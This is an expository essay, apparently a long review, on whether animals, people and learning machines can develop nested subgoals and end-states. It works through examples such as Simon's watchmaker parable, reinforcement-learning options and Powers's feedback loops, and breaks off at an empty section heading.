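# Can a system develop its own hierarchy of subgoals and end-states through evolution or learning?

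## What subroutines, subgoals and end-states are, and how to tell that a system has them

Animals, people and some artificial agents reach distant goals by first reaching nearer ones. A cook boils water to make pasta, and turns on the stove to boil the water. Psychologists and neuroscientists call such behaviour hierarchical, and since the 1950s they have argued about what in the brain produces it. Computer scientists became interested because machines that learn by trial and error handle long tasks badly unless they can group actions into larger units, which engineers often supply by hand. The question is whether natural selection, or learning within one lifetime, can produce such a hierarchy when nobody lists the goals or tunes the settings, and what conditions in the system and its surroundings would make that possible.

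### Three things that go by the name of hierarchy

Someone making coffee boils water, pours it over the grounds and adds sugar. Adding sugar itself involves grasping a spoon, scooping, moving the spoon over the cup and tipping it. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) use this example in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* and point out that the same sugar routine also serves for making tea. This makes it a subroutine, which is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that starts as a unit and can be part of several larger tasks. In a hierarchy, routines or goals contain or set smaller ones, over at least two levels.

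People who say that coffee-making is hierarchical may be making any of three claims, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them:

- Nested description: an observer can divide the behaviour into parts, and the parts into smaller parts.
- Levelled control: the mechanism that produces the behaviour has separate levels, and activity at one level selects or adjusts activity at another.
- Means and ends: the system values some states because they lead to others. It wants the water hot because it wants the coffee.

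It is easy to describe behaviour as actions nested within larger actions. *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of a person fetching a glass of milk. Opening the fridge consists of grasping the handle and pulling, so it cannot cause the grasp and the pull, because nothing causes its own parts. It is also hard to imagine an experiment that could refute this division. A claim that control is hierarchical goes further. It holds that something in the brain corresponds to "open the fridge", is separate from the commands for grasping and pulling, and causes them. This could be false, because the goal of getting milk might trigger the grasp and the pull directly. A film of the person would look the same in either case.

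The gap remains even when the description rests on careful measurement. The review *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* describes fruit-fly behaviour as approximately a tree, in which the movements of locomotion never occur during idle periods. This regularity is real, but it doesn't establish which network could produce such a tree. A flat system, with no separate levels for choosing goals and carrying them out, might produce one. *Everyday robotic action* (de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) cites a trained network of this kind that makes coffee and tea.

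Levels of control don't prove that a system has means and ends either. A coffee machine's main program might call a grinding routine for eight seconds, then a heating routine, then a pouring routine. An engineer can point to these levels in the code, but nothing in the machine treats ground coffee as a goal. When the beans run out, it still runs the grinder for eight seconds and fills the cup with hot water.

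It is also hard to say what makes one level "higher" than another. Uithol and colleagues argue that causal influence alone cannot settle this, because influence in the motor system runs both ways. Sensory feedback from a movement, for example, can change the plan that started it. They suggest ranking levels by duration instead, so that a state is higher if it stays the same while others change. The aim of getting milk ranks above the individual steps to the kitchen because it lasts throughout the walk. This criterion is sensible, and experimenters can measure it.

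### The loop that has an end-state in it

William James proposed an older account without levels in 1890, in which the sensation produced by each movement triggers the next movement, so a sequence is a chain. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley argued against this account in 1951. As de Kleijn and colleagues summarise his case, people can still carry out movements when sensory feedback is impaired, some movements follow each other too fast for feedback to arrive, and the mistakes people make suggest that they plan the sequence in advance.

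*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960) proposed replacing the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour with a loop called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. Someone filling a kettle checks whether the water has reached the line (test), runs the tap if it hasn't (operate), checks again (test), and stops when it has (exit). The operate phase can contain further TOTE loops, such as finding the tap and turning it, so the loops can form a hierarchy. The book also defines a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations. Because this definition assumes hierarchy, it isn't evidence that brains work this way. The loop is more useful because experimenters can use it to decide what to look for.

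An end-state is a state at which a routine counts as finished and towards which the system corrects its behaviour when something disturbs it. The coffee machine's grinding routine has a stopping time but no end-state, because it corrects nothing. De Kleijn and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc in which people did correct their movements. Participants pointed at a visual target, and in half of the trials the target jumped while their eyes were making their first movement towards it. Their hands went to the new position with no extra delay, although they did not notice that anything had moved. The end-state was therefore the target, wherever it was, and correcting towards it did not require awareness.

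End-states also explain how people can reach the same result through different steps, which a stored list of steps cannot. People add the sugar before the milk or after it. *Chunking of Control*, a review of how people control extended tasks, gives the example of making a note of something, which should not fail for lack of a particular pen and notepad when a pencil and a paper napkin are at hand.

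Even a thermostat has an end-state, but not every system with an end-state has subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate state that a system steers towards because reaching it helps to reach something further. A final end is an end-state that the system pursues even when it no longer leads to anything else the system values. For example, hot water is a subgoal for a coffee drinker, but it would have become a final end if that person gave up hot drinks and still kept boiling kettles.

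### Reward, value and policy

The words "because" and "values" in those definitions need a mechanism behind them, and most of the research takes it from reinforcement learning: learning by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical reward summed over time. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and arrives in a new state. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each possible action. In the standard formulation, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out, the quantity to increase is the return

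G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state s is the return that the learner can expect from s onwards if it follows its policy.

Suppose that drinking coffee yields a reward of 1, that nothing else yields any, that γ is 0.9, and that a full kettle, boiled water and a poured cup each lie one action apart, with drinking as the last action. The poured cup then has a value of 1, the boiled water 0.9 and the full kettle 0.81. Nobody rewarded the kettle. Its value comes entirely from what it leads to, and the learner can acquire that value by experience. After each step it computes a prediction error,

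δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state it has left, s′ the state it has reached and R the reward on the way. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises both V(s) and its tendency to repeat the action. Arriving unexpectedly at a state of high value makes δ positive even when R is zero, so such an arrival teaches in the way that a reward does.

On a common account, a primary reward is a reward signal that evolution or a designer fixed before the individual began to learn, while a conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus or state that has become rewarding because it came to predict primary reward. Sweetness is a primary reward for many animals, and the click that a dog trainer follows with food is a conditioned reinforcer.

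The learner in the example is flat, meaning that it picks one action at a time and has no separate level for goals. Yet it assigns value to boiled water only because boiled water leads to coffee. A system can therefore have means and ends in this weak sense without hierarchical control, so finding learned value at an intermediate state does not by itself show that the mechanism is hierarchical.

### Options, and how they nest

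To give the learner subroutines, researchers most often use options. An option is a policy with conditions for starting and stopping, which the learner chooses as if it were a single action. (Other names for much the same thing are skill, macro-action and policy chunk.) Formally it is a triple, o = ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the learner may start the option. For adding sugar, these are states with a cup and some sugar within reach.
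- π, the option's own policy, gives the action for each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination function, gives for each state the probability, from 0 to 1, that the option stops there. For adding sugar it might be 1 once the sugar is in the cup and 0 before that.

In the standard definition, an option's policy can choose only elementary actions. Klissarov and colleagues note that it can also be allowed to choose other options, which lets options nest. For example, a learner starts the option "make coffee", whose policy starts the option "add sugar". The policy of "add sugar" issues grasps and wrist movements until its termination condition, β, stops it. Control then returns to "make coffee", which selects its next step. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) observe in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* that such nesting can go to any depth.

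The triple does not include a goal. Klissarov and colleagues say that the definition does not require an option to optimise anything, and designers sometimes end an option after a fixed number of steps, much as the coffee machine stops on a timer. An option defined this way is only a subroutine. Adding a pseudo-reward, an internal reward for reaching a subgoal whether or not primary reward follows, turns it into the pursuit of that subgoal. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, therefore count a pseudo-reward function among an option's components. Papers differ in which version they use, so "the agent learned options" may mean only that it learned to run stretches of behaviour as units.

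Pseudo-reward also splits learning into two levels. In the scheme that Botvinick and colleagues describe, prediction errors that include the pseudo-reward train the sugar routine while it runs. When the routine ends, one more prediction error, covering the whole time it ran, trains the higher-level choice of whether to start it. Primary reward received at the upper level does not enter the lower-level errors. The routine can therefore get better at adding sugar to the coffee of a drinker who no longer likes it sweet, and only the upper level can learn to stop calling the routine.

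### Four tests

The evidence on animals, people and machines comes mostly from four kinds of manipulation or measurement. They bear on different claims.

1. Disturb the route. The experimenter moves the sugar bowl, blocks a doorway or pushes on an arm, and watches whether the system reaches the same state by other movements. William Powers, who from the 1950s applied engineering control theory to living things, made a procedure of this: choose the variable that you suspect the animal controls, disturb it gently, and see whether the animal's actions cancel the disturbance. Unfamiliar disturbances tell more than practised ones, since a system may have learned a separate response to each disturbance it met in training. Cooper and Shallice, whose argument de Kleijn and colleagues report, make a similar point about pancakes. A cook with the goal of a flipped pancake can swap a toss for a spatula,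 while a model without goals needs training on both. One variation helps to tell a subgoal from a final end: give the system the further result for nothing, say a cup of coffee already sweetened, and see whether it still goes for the sugar.

2. Decode the subgoal from internal activity. Researchers record from neurons or from the units of a network and fit a simple readout that predicts which intermediate state the system is heading for. The prediction has to succeed before the movements give the answer away, and the readout must be picking up more than the next movement. Neuroscience News' *How the Office Org Chart in Your Brain Helps Organize Your Actions* reports an animal study in which some neurons were active at every step of a sequence, some at the switch from one action to another, and some only when the whole sequence started or stopped. That supports levelled control. It does not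 reveal a subgoal, because a start signal need not represent any state to be reached. And information that a researcher can read out of a system may play no part in what the system does.

3. Intervene on that activity. If the experimenter replaces the pattern that goes with fetching sugar by the pattern that goes with fetching milk, and the system then completes the whole milk routine, finding the jug wherever it stands, the pattern was steering behaviour. A single altered movement shows much less, since the experimenter may simply have hit a motor command.

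4. Remove the value of the outcome. An animal that has learned to work for a food eats its fill of it, or falls ill after it, and then gets the chance to work again without receiving the food. If it stops, its actions depended on what the outcome was currently worth. If it carries on, there are two explanations: the actions may have become a habit that a familiar cue sets off, or the intermediate result may have become a final end. Disturbing the route helps to separate them, because a bare habit does not find a new way to its result. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, describe a complication. On the hierarchical account that they test, a goal-directed process chooses among whole habitual sequences. An action in the middle of a sequence could then look indifferent to the outcome although the choice of the sequence was not.

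### Evolution, learning, and results that do not hang on the settings

Natural selection and learning both adjust a system according to its results. Selection changes which heritable traits are common in a population over generations. Its measure is fitness, and an individual's whole life provides very little information about that, only the number of offspring. Learning changes a single individual, which may receive thousands of rewards and prediction errors in a day, and what it learns does not pass into its genes. Selection can also shape the primary rewards and learning mechanisms that an individual uses to build its own subgoals.

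The distinction between evolution and learning is less clear in artificial systems. A programmer can repeatedly copy and mutate the best-scoring networks, which is simulated evolution, or adjust one network's connections step by step, which is closer to learning. A network trained the second way may then run with its connections frozen, and at that stage its earlier training looks more like the evolution of an animal's ancestors than learning during the animal's own life. It is therefore safer to say which process changed what than to rely on the labels "evolution" and "learning".

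A general principle would have to hold regardless of detailed parameters. The central limit theorem in statistics is a good model. The sum of many independent random quantities, none of which dominates, tends towards a bell curve almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed. The theorem's conditions are broad and can be stated in advance. A comparable result about subgoals would still hold if the architecture changed, the network were ten times larger or smaller, or the learning rate or mutation rate were different. If subgoals appear only when the designer has fixed the number of options and how long each one lasts, those choices partly explain why the subgoals appear.

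Klissarov and colleagues point out that the benefit of dividing a task depends on how well the division matches the problem, and that a poor match can slow learning. We therefore shouldn't expect a result to hold in every environment, and the principle itself should state what conditions the environment must meet.

### Three questions for every study

A simulation by Solway and colleagues shows why we need to distinguish what researchers built into a system, what they selected or trained it for, and what arose. An artificial agent learns to travel through a set of connected rooms to a rewarded location. One version chooses only single steps. Another also has subroutines for walking to each doorway, and it finds the shortest path much sooner. A doorway is a bottleneck state, meaning that many routes between other states must pass through it. The faster agent travels by way of doorways, much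 as a person would.

The researchers built in the doorway subroutines. They trained for arrival at the rewarded location. What arose was a policy for choosing among subroutines and steps, and a saving in time. The subgoals themselves did not arise, so the simulation is evidence that suitable subgoals help a learner and no evidence that a learner will find them. (Solway and colleagues say as much: finding good subtasks is a learning problem of its own.)

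The built-in part is often harder to spot than this. A designer can build it into the architecture by giving a network one fast module and one slow one, or into the scoring by including points for intermediate achievements in the fitness or reward. It can also be in a training schedule that presents the easy parts of a task first, or in the environment, where someone chose where to put the walls and doorways.

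## Theoretical arguments that nested goals and routines should be favoured

Several theorists have argued that hierarchy should appear in complex systems even when nobody plans it, because systems with parts inside parts take less time to assemble, less space to store or less effort to learn. Most of these arguments need only school arithmetic, and working through it shows which conditions produce the advantage and how fast the advantage disappears without them.

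### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known argument is Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again from single parts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He prospers because an interruption loses him only the assembly he is working on, while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

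Suppose that the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 each time either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch only if 1,000 additions in a row go undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), and each attempt at one succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Simon compares the two men by multiplying three ratios:

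- 1/111, because Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete.
- 100/5, because an interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and costs Hora about 5.
- 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 20,000, because Tempus needs that many times more attempts for each assembly he completes.

The product is about 3,600 with these rounded figures, and Simon gives it as about 4,000.

The exact expected number of steps gives about half of that. An attempt at an assembly of n parts lasts (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p steps on average, counting the step at which the phone rings, and the watchmaker needs 1/(1 − p)ⁿ attempts on average before one succeeds. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of steps:

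E(n) = (1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1)/p

For Tempus this comes to about 23,164 attempts of 100 steps each, or 2,316,257 steps per watch. For Hora it comes to 1.106 attempts of 9.56 steps, or 10.57 steps per assembly, and the 111 assemblies in a watch take 1,174 steps. Tempus therefore needs about 1,974 times as many steps per watch as Hora.

The difference between Simon's figure and the corrected factor of 2,000 comes entirely from his counting five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Five is about right for an attempt interrupted by the phone, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and those use all ten parts. At five parts per attempt, Hora would finish a 1,000-part watch in about 614 steps, fewer than the number of parts in the watch. The correction does little harm to the argument, since a factor of 2,000 is still a large disadvantage, and Simon himself warns against taking the number seriously.

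How the ratio changes with the rate of interruption matters more:

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 0.02 | about 30 billion | 1,243 | about 24 million |

Hora's hierarchy requires 110 joins that Tempus does not need, so Tempus is slightly faster when interruptions are rare. Hora's advantage becomes large only when a typical watch would suffer several interruptions. Beyond that point, the details of his design hardly matter. If he builds ten subassemblies of 100 parts instead of using three levels, he needs 1,743 steps and still beats Tempus by a factor of about 1,300. The parable's lesson therefore holds across different settings, as a general principle should, as long as the thing being built takes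 many more steps than usually pass between interruptions.

### Subassemblies that stay together

Hora's advantage depends on finished subassemblies staying intact when the phone interrupts him. If they fell apart whenever he put them down, he would need 1,110 undisturbed steps in a row, because joining the subassemblies adds 110 steps to the 1,000 that Tempus needs. By the formula, he would then need about seven million steps per watch, three times as many as Tempus.

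Simon applies the parable to evolution by replacing the watchmaker with chance. Parts drift into a small volume, and each time they may disperse before another part arrives, unless the cluster has reached a stable form. Stable clusters accumulate and become the parts of larger clusters. The process needs no purpose because the stability of the intermediate forms gives it direction. Simon also uses this argument to explain why nature contains so many hierarchies. Among possible complex forms, he writes, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". He admits that the model isn't realistic, and thinks it probably understates the advantage of hierarchy.

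The behavioural counterpart of a stable subassembly is a routine that persists in an animal's genes or memory before the larger task that will use it exists. Grasping is a plausible case, since an animal that grasps food can already grasp when it begins to use tools. A movement that is useful only as the seventh of twelve steps is like Tempus's half-built watch, because nothing preserves it while the other eleven steps are missing.

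Simon's parable explains nested structure, but it gives no reason to expect a part that chooses goals for other parts. He defines a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems that have their own subsystems, and says explicitly that no subsystem needs authority over another, so even a diamond qualifies. *Grounding cognition*, a paper on how organisms control themselves, points out that people often stretch Simon's scheme from the mechanisms that produce things to the mechanisms that control them. It proposes a heterarchy instead, in which several controllers make decisions without forming a pyramid under a single one. Hora could assemble a watch just as fast if its finished workings were controlled this way.

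Simon's second condition is near-decomposability, which means that the interactions inside each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts. He gives the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough, but the differences between rooms take days to even out. Similarly, a kitchen task is nearly decomposable if a cook who is about to stir needs to know only that the sugar is in the cup, not how it got there. The task is no longer nearly decomposable if adding the sugar used up the only clean spoon. Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls the hope that such cross-connections are unimportant "a little optimistic". He argues that they are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to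 predict in any general way.

### Searching for a sequence of actions

Simon extends the argument from building things to finding them. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need, on average, to try half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. But if the lock is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the safe after about 500 tries. The click lets the thief keep a partial success, as stability did for Hora.

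The same arithmetic applies to a task that unfolds in time. If a learner has 4 possible actions at each step and only one sequence of 10 actions completes the task, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to try. If the learner can recognize the state that the right sequence reaches after 5 steps, it can find the first half, keep it, and then search for the second. That takes at most 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 tries, or 512 times fewer.

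The saving depends on how good the midpoint is and on how reliably the learner recognizes it:

| What the learner has | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| No midpoint | 1,048,576 |
| The right state after step 5, always recognized | 2,048 |
| The right state after step 2, always recognized | 65,552 |
| The right state after step 5, and ten other states that look the same | 12,288 |
| A midpoint that every first half seems to reach | 1,049,600 |
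| A recognizable state at the end of a five-step blind alley | about 1.07 billion |

A badly placed midpoint still helps a good deal, and so does a signal with some false alarms. But if the signal goes off after every first half, the learner has to combine each of the 1,024 first halves with each of the 1,024 second halves, which takes a few more tries than searching without a subgoal. A subgoal in a blind alley is worse. The learner reaches it quickly, but the shortest route from there to the goal has 15 steps (5 back out and 10 onwards), so the search becomes about a thousand times longer than it would have been without a subgoal. If there is no way back out, the learner never reaches the goal.

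These figures also depend on the kind of searcher. The count of 4¹⁰ assumes a searcher that treats every sequence as new, even when two sequences lead to the same place. On an open grid, only 221 squares lie within 10 steps of the start. A searcher that remembers where it has been can visit all of them, and a midpoint then reduces the search from at most 221 squares to at most 122. The midpoint saves far less in this case because remembering places already avoids much of the search that the subgoal was meant to avoid.

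A flat system can also benefit from a recognizable midpoint. The midpoint of a ten-step task, like the boiled water in the coffee example, can acquire value from what it leads to, and reaching it then strengthens the actions that led there. The search argument is therefore a good reason to value intermediate states, but a much weaker reason to have levels of control.

### Storing and running behaviour

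After finding a sequence, an animal also has to store it and carry it out. The zoologist Richard Dawkins addressed this problem in a 1976 chapter on hierarchical organization, which grew out of a conference talk. In *Growing Up in Ethology*, Dawkins (2009) recalls it as perhaps the paper he thought hardest about.

One of Dawkins's arguments concerns redundancy, meaning repetition that a shorter description could leave out. He explains in *Constraints on Perfection* that in 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow had made sense of many facts about sensory systems by assuming that they need to reduce redundancy in their input. Dawkins held that similar reasoning applies to movement and to hierarchical systems in general. If ten recipes all include the same four actions for adding sugar, a flat list stores 40 actions, while a system with a subroutine stores only 14 items, the four actions and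 ten instructions to start them. Any improvement to the shared routine also improves all ten recipes, and any damage to it harms all ten, so sharing is most useful for routines that work the same way wherever they occur.

Observers can also use redundancy to look for units of behaviour. Dawkins describes filming chickens drinking with Marian Dawkins and measuring how well each frame could be predicted from the frames before it. They treated a run of predictable frames as part of a single unit and an unpredictable moment as a decision about what to do next. The method locates boundaries between units, but a non-hierarchical system could produce such boundaries too.

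Another of Dawkins's arguments, about local administration, concerns control. A central controller that had to specify every muscle twitch would need a great deal of information, delivered quickly. It would need much less if local controllers handled the details. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* sets out modern versions of this idea. Lower levels that act with some autonomy make a system more robust and free the higher levels from micromanagement. If a lower level also receives only part of the available information, it may need less experience to learn, and it can be reused for other tasks. For example, a leg controller that receives no information about the destination can be used to walk to any destination.

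*Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* contrasts a chain of actions, which needs a single controller but is prone to disruption, with a hierarchy, which can tolerate errors but needs controllers at several levels. This extra machinery counts against hierarchy, and a chain may well be better for a short, fixed sequence in a predictable place. Hierarchy should therefore be favoured where tasks are long, share components, and often go wrong in the middle.

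### Powers's loops and how they might arise

In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, William Powers proposed that a higher level sets what a lower level should sense, rather than how much force it should apply. The lower level then adjusts its force until it senses the set value.

The basic unit is a feedback loop. It has a reference value r, which is the value that some sensed quantity ought to have, and it acts in proportion to the gap between r and the value x that it actually senses. The strength of its response is the gain, G. If a disturbance d adds to the effect of the loop's own action, then

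x = G(r − x) + d, which gives x = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Take a driver who needs the steering wheel at 20 degrees while a rut in the road pushes it 5 degrees further. With a gain of 50, the wheel settles at 19.7 degrees. With a gain of 100 it settles at 19.85. Doubling the most important setting in the loop changes the result by about a seventh of a degree, because the loop responds to the error that remains and needs no precise calculation of the force. (Real loops contain delays, and too much gain then makes them oscillate, so the freedom has limits.)

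A second loop can be added above this one. It measures the car's position in the lane, compares that with the middle of the lane, and produces an output proportional to the gap. This output becomes the steering loop's reference value, r. When a crosswind pushes the car to the left, the lane loop sets r to a wheel angle further to the right, and the steering loop produces whatever force is needed to reach that angle. A still higher loop could set the desired lane, because the driver wants to take the next exit, and so on up to very general aims.

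This arrangement combines levels of control with end-states and subgoals. Each loop corrects towards its own reference value, and the lane loop sets the reference value for the steering loop. The system steers towards a wheel angle of 20 degrees only because that helps to keep the car in its lane, and it changes the angle as soon as another one would help more. Higher loops need to be slower than the loops below them, or they would react to errors that the lower loops were about to remove. This fits the proposal to rank levels by how long their states last.

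Powers also proposed that such loops arise through a process he called reorganization. An animal inherits a small set of vital quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, and a reference value for each. When one of these quantities stays away from its reference value, a separate process begins to change the connections and gains of the control hierarchy at random. If the difference shrinks, the changes slow down or stop, and the current arrangement stays in place. If it persists or grows, the random changes continue. Powers and others later compared this to how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It swims in a straight line, then tumbles into a random new direction, and it tumbles sooner when conditions are getting worse.

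Reorganization is attractive because it needs no designer and no list of subgoals. As with Simon's safe, it would work in a system of realistic size only if partial success reduced the error. Suppose ten connections can each be on or off, and only one arrangement is correct. If the vital error falls only when all ten are right, the process has to search blindly among 1,024 arrangements. If each correct connection lowers the error a little, a process that flips one connection at random and keeps only the improvements needs about 29 tries on average, even when all ten start out wrong. Low blood sugar also doesn't show which of many loops is at fault, so random changes may damage loops that were working well.

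Reorganization relies on vital quantities, reference values for them and a process of random change, all of which are built in. If the loops are already arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer connected to the references of the next, reorganization only adjusts a hierarchy it did not create. Powers makes the stronger claim that reorganization can also produce the layers themselves, but the driving example gives no evidence for that.

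### What makes one subgoal better than another

A useful theory has to identify which subgoals are good, because a wrong one can be worse than none. In Solway and colleagues' rooms simulation, ready-made routines for reaching doorways sped up learning, but an agent given routines for walking into corners learned much more slowly than a flat one.

Their criterion scores a candidate hierarchy, meaning a particular stock of routines, on a set of tasks for which the optimal behaviour is assumed to be known. The policies inside the routines and the top-level policy for each task can be set in many ways, and the score is the fraction of these possible settings that reproduce the optimal behaviour. A high score means that a learner with this hierarchy would soon find the optimal behaviour by trying settings blindly.

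Each time a step of the optimal behaviour fixes an entry in a policy, the fraction is divided by the number of options for that entry. Within a routine, the options are the elementary actions. At the top level there are more options, because the learner can also choose among routines. A step that repeats what a routine already contains does not reduce the fraction.

We can apply this to two rooms joined by a door. The agent has four elementary moves, starts in one room, and has to reach various goals in the other. The doorway is 5 steps from the start, and each goal is 5 steps beyond it. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that any extra routine is available in every square.

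- With no routines, the agent makes 10 choices among 4 moves for each goal, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities per goal.
- With a routine for reaching the doorway, it makes one choice to start the routine and 5 more choices in the second room, each among 5 possibilities. That is 5⁶ = 15,625 per goal, plus a single cost of 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities for filling in the routine itself.
- With a routine for reaching an irrelevant corner, it still has to make all 10 choices, but now among 5 possibilities each. That is 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 per goal, about nine times as many as with no routines.

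Making the corner routine available does harm even if the optimal behaviour never uses it, which is one reason to expect a learner with corner routines to be slow.

Taking logarithms converts these products into bits, the unit of information, and shows how many goals the agent must have before the doorway reduces the total. Without routines the agent needs 20 bits per goal. With the doorway it needs about 13.9 bits per goal, plus 10 bits once for the routine. The hierarchy therefore takes more bits for one goal (23.9 against 20), slightly fewer for two (37.9 against 40), and 149 against 200 for ten. On this measure, a creature with a single task does not benefit from using the doorway as a subgoal. The advantage comes from reuse, as one would also expect from Dawkins's argument about redundancy.

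Solway and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring hierarchy also needs the fewest bits to describe the optimal behaviour and minimizes the average number of blind attempts a learner makes before solving a task (a geometric mean, so a few very hard tasks do not dominate it). In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, the best hierarchy divides the possible arrangements into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Crossing between regions requires moving the largest disk, which is possible in very few arrangements. In most of their examples the best boundaries fall at bottlenecks of this kind, which gives some justification for the many algorithms that look for bottleneck states directly.

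The result depends somewhat on which of several equally short paths counts as the correct one. When the researchers varied this choice, the best division always separated the rooms at the doorways, but sometimes it also singled out a square near the middle of a room. They attributed this to paths that happened to run through the same few squares, and chose a more representative set of paths to avoid it. An animal that always takes the same route across an open field might create a similar artificial bottleneck.

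### Counting the cost of planning

Another family of criteria is based on the effort of thinking. Carlos Correa, Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a good set of subgoals balances the quality of the plans it produces against the computation needed to produce them. The planner uses some search method to get from one subgoal to the next, and the theory penalises both the computation used in the search and the steps the planner then takes.

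This can disagree with a criterion based on optimal behaviour, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a goal lies 10 steps away, with four possible moves at each step, and that a conspicuous tree stands a little off the route, 6 steps from both the start and the goal. Planning the direct route requires a search through up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, while planning each leg of the route through the tree separately requires at most 2 × 4⁶ = 8,192 in total. The detour adds two steps but avoids searching over a million sequences, so it is worthwhile if examining a sequence takes more effort than about two millionths of a step. Solway and colleagues score hierarchies by how well they encode the shortest paths, so a tree that lies on none of those paths contributes nothing to the score.

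Counting planning cost also makes the choice of a good subgoal depend on the search method. The tree is valuable to a planner that tries every sequence, but it may only waste two steps for one that remembers which squares it has visited, or that can see the goal and walk towards it. Two animals in the same field could then have different best subgoals because they plan differently. Experiments on how people divide up tasks can help to decide between the criteria, but this dependence is a difficulty for any principle meant to identify good subgoals from the environment alone.

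### Limits on what hierarchy can deliver

Good subgoals can be hard to find even when we know what makes them good. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2019), Yuu Jinnai, David Abel and colleagues showed that choosing the smallest set of options that brings planning time under a given limit is NP-hard. This means that, in the worst cases, every known way of finding that set takes time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Even with only 100 states, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 subgoals.

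This hardness result concerns finding the best set of subgoals in the worst case. Natural selection and learning only need subgoals that are better than the available alternatives, in environments that may be much easier than the worst case. Still, the result means that the existence of an optimal hierarchy is not enough reason to expect a learner to find it. Solway and colleagues ran into this difficulty in practice. They searched for the best divisions of their small graphs with a genetic algorithm, a computer search modelled on natural selection, using 2,000 candidates in each generation. Because this search doesn't guarantee the best answer, they restarted it 20 times for the rooms and up to 1,000 times for other graphs. They also allowed only two levels of hierarchy to keep the calculation manageable.

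A hierarchy can also make behaviour worse after learning is complete. If the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, the best flat policy does at least as well as any combination of routines, because it can choose the best action everywhere. Suppose a goal is 5 steps from the start, and the agent has only two routines, one that walks 8 steps to a doorway and one that walks 3 steps from the doorway to the goal. The agent will take 11 steps however long it trains. Letting it also choose single steps allows it to learn the 5-step path, but the extra options slow learning. Unless the routines happen to fit the tasks, a designed or evolved hierarchy will therefore lead to either worse final behaviour or slower learning.

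Uncertainty adds a further disadvantage, because a routine that made sense when it started may not make sense a moment later. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate how this affects training from how it affects acting. They compare an agent that runs each chosen subtask to its end with one that reconsiders its choice at every step, using the same fixed set of subtasks. In a small grid world with a one-point penalty per step, an agent that was trained to finish each subtask, and did so, needed 12 steps on average. The same trained agent needed 11 when it could reconsider at every step. An agent trained to reconsider needed 8 when it could do so, but 14 when it had to finish every subtask.

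Of the 4 steps lost to commitment, 1 came from the way the agent acted and 3 from what it had learned to choose. This compares ways of running one hierarchy and does not show how far the best of them falls short of a flat policy. Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering at every step never lowers the return in a two-level hierarchy, provided that the policy choosing among subtasks was optimal for the way it originally ran and the policies inside the subtasks stay the same. In deeper hierarchies, the guarantee also requires that everything a lower task can call is available to the task above it. In their counterexample, this condition is not met, and interruption from above makes the result worse because the levels were pursuing different rewards.

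Commitment still helps during learning. Liu and Jing note that an agent that sticks with a subtask reaches places it would rarely reach by choosing each step independently. For instance, an agent choosing at random among four directions goes straight ahead five times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore propose that an agent should finish its subtasks while it gathers experience, but reconsider them freely when it applies what it has learned. A mature animal or trained network might thus interrupt its routines so often that its behaviour looks flat, even though it could never have learned that behaviour without them.

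### From useful to found

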